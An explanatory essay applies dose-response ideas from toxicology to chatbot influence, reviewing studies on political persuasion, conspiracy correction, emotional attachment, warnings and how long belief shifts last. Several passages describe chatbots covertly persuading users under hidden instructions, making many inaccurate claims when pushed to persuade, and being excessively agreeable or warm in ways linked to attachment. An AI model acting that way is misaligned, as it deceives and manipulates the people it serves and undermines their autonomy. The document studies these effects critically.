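# Dose and response in AI influence on beliefs, decisions and mental health

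## What is a dose of AI influence?

Dose-response research studies how the size of an effect depends on the size of an exposure. It began in toxicology and pharmacology, where the exposure is usually a chemical. Its founding maxim, that the dose alone makes the poison, goes back to the sixteenth-century physician Paracelsus. Some researchers now apply the same idea to chatbots, conversational programs built on large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write more of it). A chatbot can argue for a political candidate, advise on a medicine or keep someone company. In each case, researchers can ask whether more exposure has a larger effect on people, and whether some amount is too small to have any effect.

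Toxicologists break such questions down in a standard way. *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, starts with who is at risk, how they are exposed, what the health effects are and how long those effects take to appear. The agency's assessors then look for the dose-response relationship, which is how the likelihood and severity of harm vary with the amount and conditions of exposure, including its duration.

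The question of dose now applies to chatbots because people use them for more than finding information. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third of respondents had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% of respondents did so daily. A small share of users may be harmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI figure that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The report adds that indicators of emotional dependence are associated with heavy use. This would be expected if greater use caused more dependence, but also if lonely people simply talked to chatbots more, and much of the difficulty in studying the subject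 is telling these explanations apart.

### What to count

Even for a chemical, one number is not enough to describe a dose. UC Davis' *Dose*, a page from a toxicology tutorial, defines a dose as the amount someone gets at one time, but also calls for the number of doses, their frequency and the total period. For example, thirty milligrams of strychnine at once could kill an adult, whereas three milligrams a day for ten days should not, because the body can often repair the damage between doses. Opinions and moods may also recover between conversations, but the total minutes of use cannot show whether they do.

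Minutes and sessions are still the easiest doses to log, but they are crude, since ten minutes on a spreadsheet formula count the same as ten minutes on a divorce. The alternative is to measure content, including the number of messages, their subject and the claims in them. The choice of unit can greatly affect how common a phenomenon appears. OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users corresponds to only 0.03% of messages, so the same phenomenon appears five times rarer when measured by messages than by users.

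Strength is a separate quantity, the effect an AI system has per unit of exposure. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models persuaded people most and xAI's Grok least. A chat with Claude is therefore a different exposure from a chat with Grok, as a glass of whisky is different from a glass of beer. Strength can also depend on a trait such as warmth. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder in five steps, and they call the setting a dose. Strength is the more exact word, because the schedule of five to ten minutes of conversation each weekday was the same at every setting.

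Dose can also be measured as length of use, in months or years. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a deactivation experiment, a randomised trial in which existing users stop using a product for a time. They assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the reduction was larger among people with older accounts. The effect did not vary with how many minutes a day people had spent with AI beforehand, so the team would have found no sign that past exposure mattered if it had recorded only minutes.

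That result may not be due to account age itself, because researchers cannot randomise account age and people who signed up early may differ from latecomers in other ways. The trial also admitted only people who used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day, so it provides no evidence about lighter use, where one would look for a harmless level.

### Assigned and delivered dose

Toxicologists distinguish the administered dose, the amount given, from the absorbed dose, which the National Research Council's *Toxicological Effects of Methylmercury* (2000) defines as the amount that gets through the body's barriers, such as the skin or the lining of the gut. The equivalents for chatbots are the assigned dose, which the researchers intended, and the delivered dose, the influence that a person actually received.

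Zhao and colleagues could check whether participants kept to their assignment, because a browser extension blocked AI sites and recorded lapses. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group did. The trial therefore estimates the effect of being told to stop, which is probably a little smaller than the effect of stopping. Designers of online therapy face the same problem and sometimes set a minimum amount that counts as completed treatment. *Fidelity of Delivery and Contextual Factors Influencing Children's Level of Engagement* evaluates a programme for children and young people with tics, in which the clinical team offered ten chapters and required the first four for treatment to count as complete.

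In politics, the gap between exposure in experiments and in real life could be enormous. Researchers pay participants in persuasion experiments to talk to a chatbot, but voters have no such incentive. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) therefore split persuasion into two steps, "receive" and "accept", because a message has to reach someone before it can convince them. David Rand, whose team has tested chatbots on voters, likewise calls getting people to engage at all "a high bar to clear" in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). As a hypothetical example, if a chatbot moves the people who talk to it by four points, but only one in twenty invited voters talks to it, the average effect across all invited voters is 0.2 points.

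Random assignment protects only the comparison between assigned doses. If researchers instead sort participants by the dose they actually took, those who finish every session are likely to be keener, lonelier or less busy than those who drop out. Comparing the two groups then mixes the effect of the chatbot with the effect of these differences.

### Four shapes of curve

A dose-response curve plots the size of the effect against the size of the dose. In the simplest case it is a straight line, so each extra unit of dose adds the same amount of effect. The EPA uses such a line by default for substances that cause cancer when it knows too little about how they do so. It draws the line from the lowest well-measured dose down to zero, which implies that any exposure carries some risk.

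A threshold is a dose below which there is no effect and above which there is one. Write E(d) for the outcome at dose d and E₀ for the outcome with no exposure. The simplest threshold curve is then

E(d) = E₀ when d ≤ T, and E(d) = E₀ + b × (d − T) when d > T

where T is the threshold and b is the slope beyond it. People differ in susceptibility, meaning how strongly they respond to a given dose, and so each person may have a different T. The EPA defines the threshold of a population as the lowest of its members' thresholds. An hour a day might do nothing to the average user and still lie above the population threshold. (Regulators often work instead with a benchmark dose, the dose at which a fitted curve reaches a small increase in harm that they chose in advance.)

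On a saturating curve each further unit adds less than the one before. Pharmacologists usually describe it with the Emax model, which the software manual page *emax* gives as

E(d) = E₀ + Emax × d / (ED50 + d)

Here Emax is the largest change that any dose could produce, and ED50 is the dose that produces half of it. Suppose a chatbot could shift opinion by at most 10 points, with an ED50 of 5 minutes. A 5-minute conversation would shift opinion by 5 points, a 10-minute one by 6.7 and a 20-minute one by 8.

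The last shape is the inverted U, where a middle dose has the largest effect. It occasionally appears in medicine. *Design considerations and analysis planning of a phase 2a proof of concept*, a paper on planning an arthritis trial, mentions two cases in one drug company's data where the response probably fell at higher doses and the Emax model failed to fit. Kirk and colleagues found the same shape for warmth, with moderately warm chatbots producing the most attachment. Warmth is a measure of strength, though, and attachment could still change linearly with minutes of use.

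The effect of limiting use depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. If the curve has a threshold, light users below it have nothing to gain from cutting down. If it saturates early, most of the effect occurs in the first few minutes, so heavy users who halve their time will see little change.

### Which effects count

A chatbot, like a chemical, has no single dose-response curve. The EPA notes that the same substance may have different curves for weight loss and death. The outcome a study measures is its endpoint, and endpoints for AI influence fall into three families. The first is beliefs and decisions, such as support for a policy or the choice of a treatment. The second is reliance and skill, where reliance means acting on an AI system's output or handing it a task, whether or not this is wise. The third is mental health, including loneliness, depression and dependence, in which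 someone keeps wanting the AI system despite enjoying it less or being harmed. Results can differ even within one family. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI lowered loneliness but left emotional state and general well-being roughly unchanged.

Beliefs need separate treatment because a changed belief is not in itself a harm. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment in which Harris voters talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Trump, and moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale. The size of that shift doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. Voters who learned something true and relevant are better informed, while those who believed an invented statistic are worse off. The chatbots in this research did spread misinformation, the right-leaning ones more than the left-leaning. Hidden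 steering can also undermine autonomy, the ability to form beliefs and make decisions by one's own reasoning, even when the new belief is correct.

Toxicology allows for this distinction. A dose at the "no-observed-adverse-effect level" may well produce effects, as long as none of them is adverse. But the EPA's usual next step would work badly for chatbots. Its assessors pick the adverse effect, or precursor to one, that appears at the lowest dose, assuming that preventing it will prevent everything worse. With chatbots, the first effect to appear may well be a change of opinion, and a rule that prevented every change of opinion would rule out good arguments along with bad ones.

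### How studies report effects

The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign doses by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. The deactivation experiment, for example, randomly assigned people to fourteen-day and one-day groups. Most figures on heavy use instead describe self-selected exposure, in which people choose their own dose and their reasons for choosing it may also explain the outcome. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for help with their mental health, compared with almost half of those in severe psychological distress. A survey of people who use AI for this purpose would therefore find them unusually distressed even if the chatbots were helping them.

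Studies report effects in several units. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so support that goes from 40% to 44% has risen by four percentage points, or a tenth of its starting level. Researchers often use the same unit for steps on a scale from 0 to 100. Questionnaires on loneliness or mood have no natural unit, so researchers usually use the standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely people spread around the average. Zhao and colleagues found a 0.10 SD reduction in loneliness. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. This is a small change for one person, but it might still matter across millions of people.

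The number needed to harm (NNH) translates a difference in risk into people. It is how many must be exposed for one additional person to be harmed:

NNH = 1 / (risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed)

Kirk and colleagues estimate a number needed to harm of 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, a difference in risk of a little over four percentage points. They counted as harm a pattern in which people became sadder each week about ending their conversations while liking the chatbot less, which is at most an early sign of dependence. The comparison group also used a chatbot, so the figure does not measure the risk of using a chatbot rather than none.

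### Where the comparison with a drug is weak

Unlike a tablet, which has the same contents for everyone who takes it, a chatbot adapts each reply to what the person has just written, and the person's next message responds to that reply. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), by a group that includes clinicians in British mental health services, describes how a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases could reinforce each other until a mistaken belief becomes entrenched. On this account, what causes the harm develops during the conversation, so nobody could have measured it beforehand.

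Users also set the strength themselves, often without realizing it. Kirk and colleagues simulated people who asked a chatbot halfway through a conversation to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool. When written instructions had set the model's manner, it shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth. The team's own method, which acts on the model's internal activity, kept the manner almost constant. That stability is useful in an experiment, but in ordinary life anyone can ask for a warmer companion and get one.

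A patient who asks a chatbot about a headache may choose how long the conversation lasts but very little of what it contains. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) examines conversations between patients and a health chatbot, and finds that the chatbot, rather than the patient, usually brought up a given test or medicine. When the chatbot discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time, but it usually added a warning when it discussed medicines.

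Equal doses can also affect people differently. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated users with various vulnerabilities and aims, and found that the same aim could be fairly safe with one vulnerability and harmful with another. Some patients are more susceptible to a drug than others too, but a chatbot, unlike a drug, also changes what it delivers depending on the user.

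The language of addiction fits AI use only loosely for now. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of twelve studies that found meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but did not show a distinct behavioural addiction. Kirk and colleagues note another mismatch, which is that a larger dose of an addictive drug typically deepens dependence, whereas their warmest chatbot put people off.

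The biggest problem with the dose comparison is probably that the response can change the next dose. Someone who grows attached to a chatbot comes back sooner and stays longer, so heavy use is partly a result of the effect being studied. Drugs of abuse work the same way, and researchers who study them also have trouble inferring cause from consumption. Records of who used a chatbot and for how long cannot establish on their own that use causes the effect. To test that, researchers have to set the amount of use themselves.

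## Does more persuasion in one conversation change beliefs more?

In persuasion experiments, researchers control the exposure, though usually for a single conversation. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. A comparison group has no persuasive conversation, and the difference between the groups' final ratings is the persuasive effect. Few of these experiments vary how long people talk, but most vary what goes into the conversation, so they can show which element people respond to and whether more of it has a larger effect.

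The largest set of experiments comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with about 77,000 participants in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The team compared four ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

- Model scale. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added 1.6 points.
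- Post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, equal in scale but with different post-training, were 3.5 points apart. The team also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of a dozen or more candidate replies, which added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it.
- Prompting, or the written instructions a model receives. Telling it to rely on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.
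- Personalisation. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

The methods that persuaded more also supplied more information. Prompts that produced more fact-checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Their conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6, and 30% of those claims were rated inaccurate, compared with 16%. The false claims were probably a by-product of producing so many, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

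This looks like a dose-response relation with the number of claims as the dose. But the team randomised the prompts, not the claims, and a prompt that asks for facts may also change the tone and length of a reply. The figure of 0.3 points is also the slope of a straight line, which assumes that the thirtieth claim has as much effect as the third.

### AI held to human speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to varying the dose directly. They compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in typed conversations about ten British policy questions. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite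 debaters, four of them world champions. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and later practised against the AI that had beaten them in two four-hour sessions.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
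| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without restrictions | about 14 |

The second-to-last row is the most useful for the question of dose. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The team therefore made the AI send messages of about 55 words after a wait of about 92 seconds. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it level with the coached debaters. The number of claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12, but the number of turns hardly changed (6.4 instead of 6.5), so measuring dose by turns would have missed the difference.

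The restriction also made the conversations slower, and participants enjoyed them less and felt less understood, although their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell nearly twice as far. The debaters' results also suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised their number of claims by 54%, or only 1.6 per conversation, so coached debaters must have made four or five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive.

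Across thirteen human and AI conditions, however, the number of claims predicted persuasion well. When Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the effect against the logarithm of the number of claims, a straight line accounted for 89% of the variation. On that line, each doubling adds the same amount, so going from 5 claims to 10 should do as much as going from 20 to 40. Each extra claim therefore adds less than the one before, though the total effect has no fixed ceiling. In the two AI conditions alone, the first 12 claims went with a shift of 9.7 points, or 0.8 points each, and the next 25 with a further 4.2 points, or less than 0.2 each.

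### Half the words, no detectable loss

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. The researchers recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, had each describe it and the evidence for it, and then had an AI model argue against it. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 people, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points from about 80. The researchers then removed, one at a time, elements of the conversation that might explain the effect.

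Telling the AI to be as brief as possible cut its words per conversation from 1,226 to 588 and its claims from 26.2 to 17.7. Belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the full version. When told not to use evidence or reasoning, the AI still said that the theory was false and used stories and emotional appeals, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

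So halving the words made no visible difference, while removing the facts destroyed most of the effect. Do these results conflict with the trials against human experts, where cutting the AI's output clearly weakened it? One way to check is to draw a saturating Emax curve through the two AI results from those trials. It comes out as

shift in points = 17.5 × claims / (9.7 + claims)

On this curve, the effect reaches half its maximum within the first ten claims. Such a curve will always fit two results exactly, so the fit is no evidence for it. But the curve does predict that cutting the claims from 26.2 to 17.7 would reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, while a straight line at 0.3 points per claim predicts a reduction of about 2.6.

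The conspiracy experiment could not reliably have detected either predicted difference. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six or seven points and would often have missed smaller ones. Its 95% credible interval, the range that the analysis gives a 95% chance of containing the true difference, ran from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.9. The curve's prediction is at the very edge of that range, and the straight line's is outside it. This slightly favours saturation, but the comparison is only weak evidence because the two teams counted claims in different ways and studied different kinds of belief. It does show that the two findings are compatible. The brief conversations still contained more claims than the restricted AI had made, and were probably already on the flatter part of the curve.

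Two studies found that a single message had most of the effect of a full conversation. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with one message tailored to the participant's belief, and it kept an estimated 79% of the effect. In the levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o, which takes about a minute to read, moved opinion by 6.1 points, about two thirds of the roughly 9 points from a nine-minute conversation.

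Another explanation for the plateau is that relevance matters more than volume. Someone may believe a conspiracy theory for two or three reasons, and once a chatbot has answered those, further facts have no effect. Opinions on housing or immigration rest on more considerations, so a longer list of claims is more likely to include one that matters to the listener. If so, the curve would flatten earlier for some beliefs than for others. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive, say, 5, 10, 20 or 40 claims on the same topic, which none of these experiments did.

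### When in the conversation people move

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation cannot show when a belief changed, so Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their view after every message from the AI. About half barely changed their view at any point. The others shifted a lot early on and then moved partway back. The analysis covered only 84 conversations, and asking people to restate their opinion every few minutes may itself affect it. But *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports something similar for the control condition of its experiment with five-turn dialogues. People's acceptance rose after the first turn, but from the third turn on, it did not differ significantly from the turn before.

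If this pattern is general, the average curve combines two groups of people. A longer conversation would have little further effect on those who have already changed their beliefs, and perhaps none on those who were never going to. The curve would then flatten partly because of differences between people, and adding more claims would not prevent that.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

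To compare chatbots with existing campaign methods, Chen and colleagues showed some participants a real campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with the AI models raised it by 20.3. The gap was wider on the minimum wage, where the effect was 13.6 points for the conversations and 5.9 for the video. But a technical fault had blanked out the minimum wage video, so the researchers took the 5.9 figure from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants.

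The chatbots had a larger effect per exposure, but the exposures differed in length. The median conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, which would take over two minutes just to read. On immigration, the advertisement had two thirds of the chatbots' effect in a minute or less, so it may well have been stronger per minute of attention. This would be expected if persuasion has most of its effect in the first minute.

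The same experiments are also the best evidence against the idea that information is always what makes a chatbot persuasive. Chen and colleagues gave the models the prompt that had worked best in the levers experiments. In their second experiment, in November 2025, it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 somewhat more persuasive, but it cut the effect of GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0. Opinions also did not change more in conversations that cited more sources and numbers, but they did in conversations that urged people to do something, such as call their representative. That last result is only a correlation, and a chatbot may be quicker to suggest action to someone who already seems convinced. The drop for GPT-5 is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the prompts at random.

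### Moving people to act

Which part of a conversation matters also depends on the outcome being measured. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

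The researchers compared eight strategies. Providing information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes to the petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The researchers detected no correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing, either across the strategies or across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. More information may have little effect on existing supporters, but asking them to sign now can be enough to get their signature.

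A curve that relates claims to opinions therefore can't predict what people will do. Facts can still move people to act, despite the weakness of issue information. In the trials against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, participants gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser.

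### An ordinary chatbot is not a zero dose

All these chatbots were instructed to persuade. Most people use assistants without such instructions, and *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those people can safely be treated as an unexposed group. In the study, 616 people in the UK rated whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a comparison group only recorded their own views.

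When the researchers told the model to hold the position that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved 0.96 points in that direction. Telling it to hold the opposite position moved opinions 0.38 points the other way. When they assigned it no position, opinions still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough", almost two fifths as far as when the model was told to take that side.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o leaned one way by default. It offered new facts or examples in 73% of the conversations where it had no assigned position, so people in those conversations were receiving arguments too. Flattery doesn't seem to have been the cause. The researchers coded the model as excessively agreeable in 98% of these conversations, but across the experiment this behaviour wasn't associated with how far opinions moved. People did tend to find the chatbot more persuasive when it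 was excessively agreeable, which suggests that people are poor judges of how much they were influenced.

The experiment tested one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and some people may have felt awkward about giving a less feminist answer after the conversation. Still, the result matters for how other experiments choose their comparison groups. A conversation about the disputed topic with a supposedly neutral assistant is a low dose, so using it as the baseline would hide part of the effect. Hackenburg's and Costello's teams avoided this by having their comparison groups chat about something else, such as cats and dogs.

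### Lowering the response at the same exposure

How much a conversation changes people's beliefs depends on how guarded they are as well as on what the chatbot writes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot and varied only what they learned about it beforehand. Those who saw no notice moved 12.6 points, and those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated moved 13.1. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its purpose, and moved only 6.3.

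The label probably failed because people already knew what it told them. At least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. The third group's response was half the size of the response among those who saw no notice, even though the third group wrote slightly more messages, so lower exposure doesn't explain the difference.

A general warning about AI persuasion may work about as well as one that names the chatbot's side. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a few sentences explaining that a language model can be instructed to persuade and may selectively present one side of an issue. Over two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's political views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Also telling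 participants which side the chatbot would argue made no significant difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly, so people seem to have become more wary of the argument than of the technology.

The change averaged about two points on a 100-point scale, which is less impressive than the percentage sounds. The percentage is also based on the whole change between the first and second ratings, which may include more than persuasion. The chatbot usually argued against the participant's starting view, and people with strong views tend to give a slightly milder answer the second time anyway. Random assignment makes the comparison between warned and unwarned people sound, but it is less certain what share of the actual persuasion the warning prevented.

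Warnings may do less when the argument corrects a factual mistake. In one version of the conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the notice, and the analysis gave at least a 97% probability that the conversation kept half or more of its effect. This is only a hint, because the notices differed in wording as well as in subject. If it holds up, warnings would weaken political campaigns more than they weaken good corrections.

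None of these experiments tested a warning outside a paid survey. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete at least two rounds of conversation, but a voter who read that a chatbot had been instructed to persuade them could leave. The warning would then reduce the amount of persuasion they received as well as its effect on their beliefs. But people who see the same warning every day may stop reading it.

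## Do the effects of persuasion build up over weeks?

According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, nearly all persuasion experiments measured opinions immediately after the conversation, and long follow-ups were rare. But people who use chatbots tend to come back, so the effect of months of use depends on how much of one conversation's influence is left when the next one starts. If almost none is left, a hundred conversations may change a belief little more than one does, but if most of it remains, small shifts could add up to a large one.

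### A simple model of build-up

Suppose each conversation shifts a belief by d points, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. The total is d after the first conversation, d + rd after the second and d + rd + r²d after the third. After n conversations it is

total shift = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches d/(1 − r). At that ceiling, the amount that fades between two conversations is d, so each new conversation only replaces what has worn off.

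In the longest follow-up so far, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had taken part in their trials of AI against expert human persuaders. On the policy questions, 2,782 people, a little over two thirds, rated their views again five to ten months after the conversation (median ten). Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so r is about 0.15 and the ceiling is 12.9/0.85, or about 15 points. The total would be 12.9 points after one conversation, 14.8 after two and 15.1 after three, and would then hardly change.

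The 95% interval for the surviving effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so r could be between 0.03 and 0.26. The ceiling would then be between 13 and 17 points, a fairly narrow range given how uncertain r is. People would reach that ceiling only at the end of a conversation, and only about 2 points would be left just before the next one.

The 15-point ceiling applies to conversations about ten months apart, but regular users talk to chatbots far more often. A shorter gap leaves less time for the effect to fade, so r is higher. In the levers experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. With monthly conversations, the ceiling would then be 1.6 to 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation, or 20 to 22 points if d were still 12.9. Neither follow-up provides a value of r for weekly conversations. If 80% of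 the effect remained after each week, the formula would give a ceiling of 65 points, which is hard to believe on a 100-point scale where many people start near the middle.

The model is wrong there because it gives every conversation the same effect. A second conversation about the same policy would probably repeat many of the claims from the first, and someone who already agrees can't be persuaded much further. Both would lower d over time, which would also lower the true ceiling.

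The model also assumes that old and new shifts fade at the same rate, which could make its estimate too low. If people lost 60% of the effect every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet 15% remained in the trials against experts. The two follow-ups covered different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of a shift fades quickly and a small part lasts. If each conversation left 1.9 points that never faded, ten conversations would leave 19 points.

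Finally, the model leaves out people who argue the other side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. The model predicts that if two equally persuasive chatbots took turns arguing opposite sides, the belief would swing back and forth without building up.

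### How long a single conversation lasts

The evidence on r differs a lot by type of belief. In the trials against experts, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, so the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as they did. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could not detect any effect of the original conversation with the AI on how much they gave to charity. The team had registered its plans in advance for the main trials but not for the follow-up, so these results deserve slightly less weight.

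In the election experiments, about a third of the shift in voters' preferences remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The chatbot had moved support by nearly four points in the American trials, so the remaining shift there would be little more than one point.

Corrections of conspiracy beliefs seem to last much longer. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 cut belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%. The reduction persisted two months later. This may be because people who learn that a key piece of evidence is false seldom hear new arguments for it, whereas they hear about housing or immigration every week. In the model, r would be high for such beliefs, but a correction needs to work only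 once.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report effects that did not fade over two weeks. Fifty-three people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person's initial rating was above the midpoint, and for strictness if it was below.

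Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. The difference between 7.0 and 6.8 was not statistically significant, and only 47 people came back, too few to tell whether the effect grew, held steady or faded somewhat. Teng and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as having grown stronger. The overall comparison between the two chatbots at two weeks was only just significant (p = 0.043), after the team had removed two outliers.

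Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. Ratings of the comparison cases started near the middle, so they would drift little. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction of the argument at random would have been simpler.

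In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked with GPT-4, which tried to strengthen their political views, tried to weaken them, or discussed something non-political. The attempts to weaken views lowered people's confidence in their beliefs on housing, immigration and economic policy, and this effect lasted for up to 21 days. The attempts to strengthen views had no detectable effect on confidence. With about forty times as many people as the moral-judgement study, this experiment is much better evidence that an effect can last for weeks. It also bears on the worry that a chatbot which always agrees will gradually make people more extreme. If one such conversation doesn't increase someone's confidence, the model predicts that many won't either, though the fiftieth conversation could have a different effect from the first.

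### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

All these studies gave people one round of persuasion and then waited. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, kept the persuasion going. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups, all of which used a chatbot over eight weeks:

- The stealth group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
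- A comparison group had the same chatbot without the hidden instructions.
- The third group also had the ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation 21. With roughly a thousand people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference as small as 0.034. The experiment therefore found no clear build-up, and if there was any, the total effect was about a tenth of that of one open conversation.

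The stealth effect was 9% of the open one, which could be because the hidden arguments were less persuasive or because people seldom received them. The assigned dose was eight weeks of stealth persuasion, but the dose each person received depended on how often they brought up the policy. Most people use chatbots for work, study and everyday questions, so many may never have mentioned it. The average is consistent with only one person in eleven having received a hidden argument by the end, if that argument was as persuasive as an open conversation. It is also consistent with everyone having received hidden arguments that were a tenth as strong.

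Other experiments suggest that hiding the purpose does not in itself weaken persuasion. In one version of their conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues removed the instruction to persuade and left the AI to provide relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard version. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the chatbot was twice as persuasive when people did not know its instructions.

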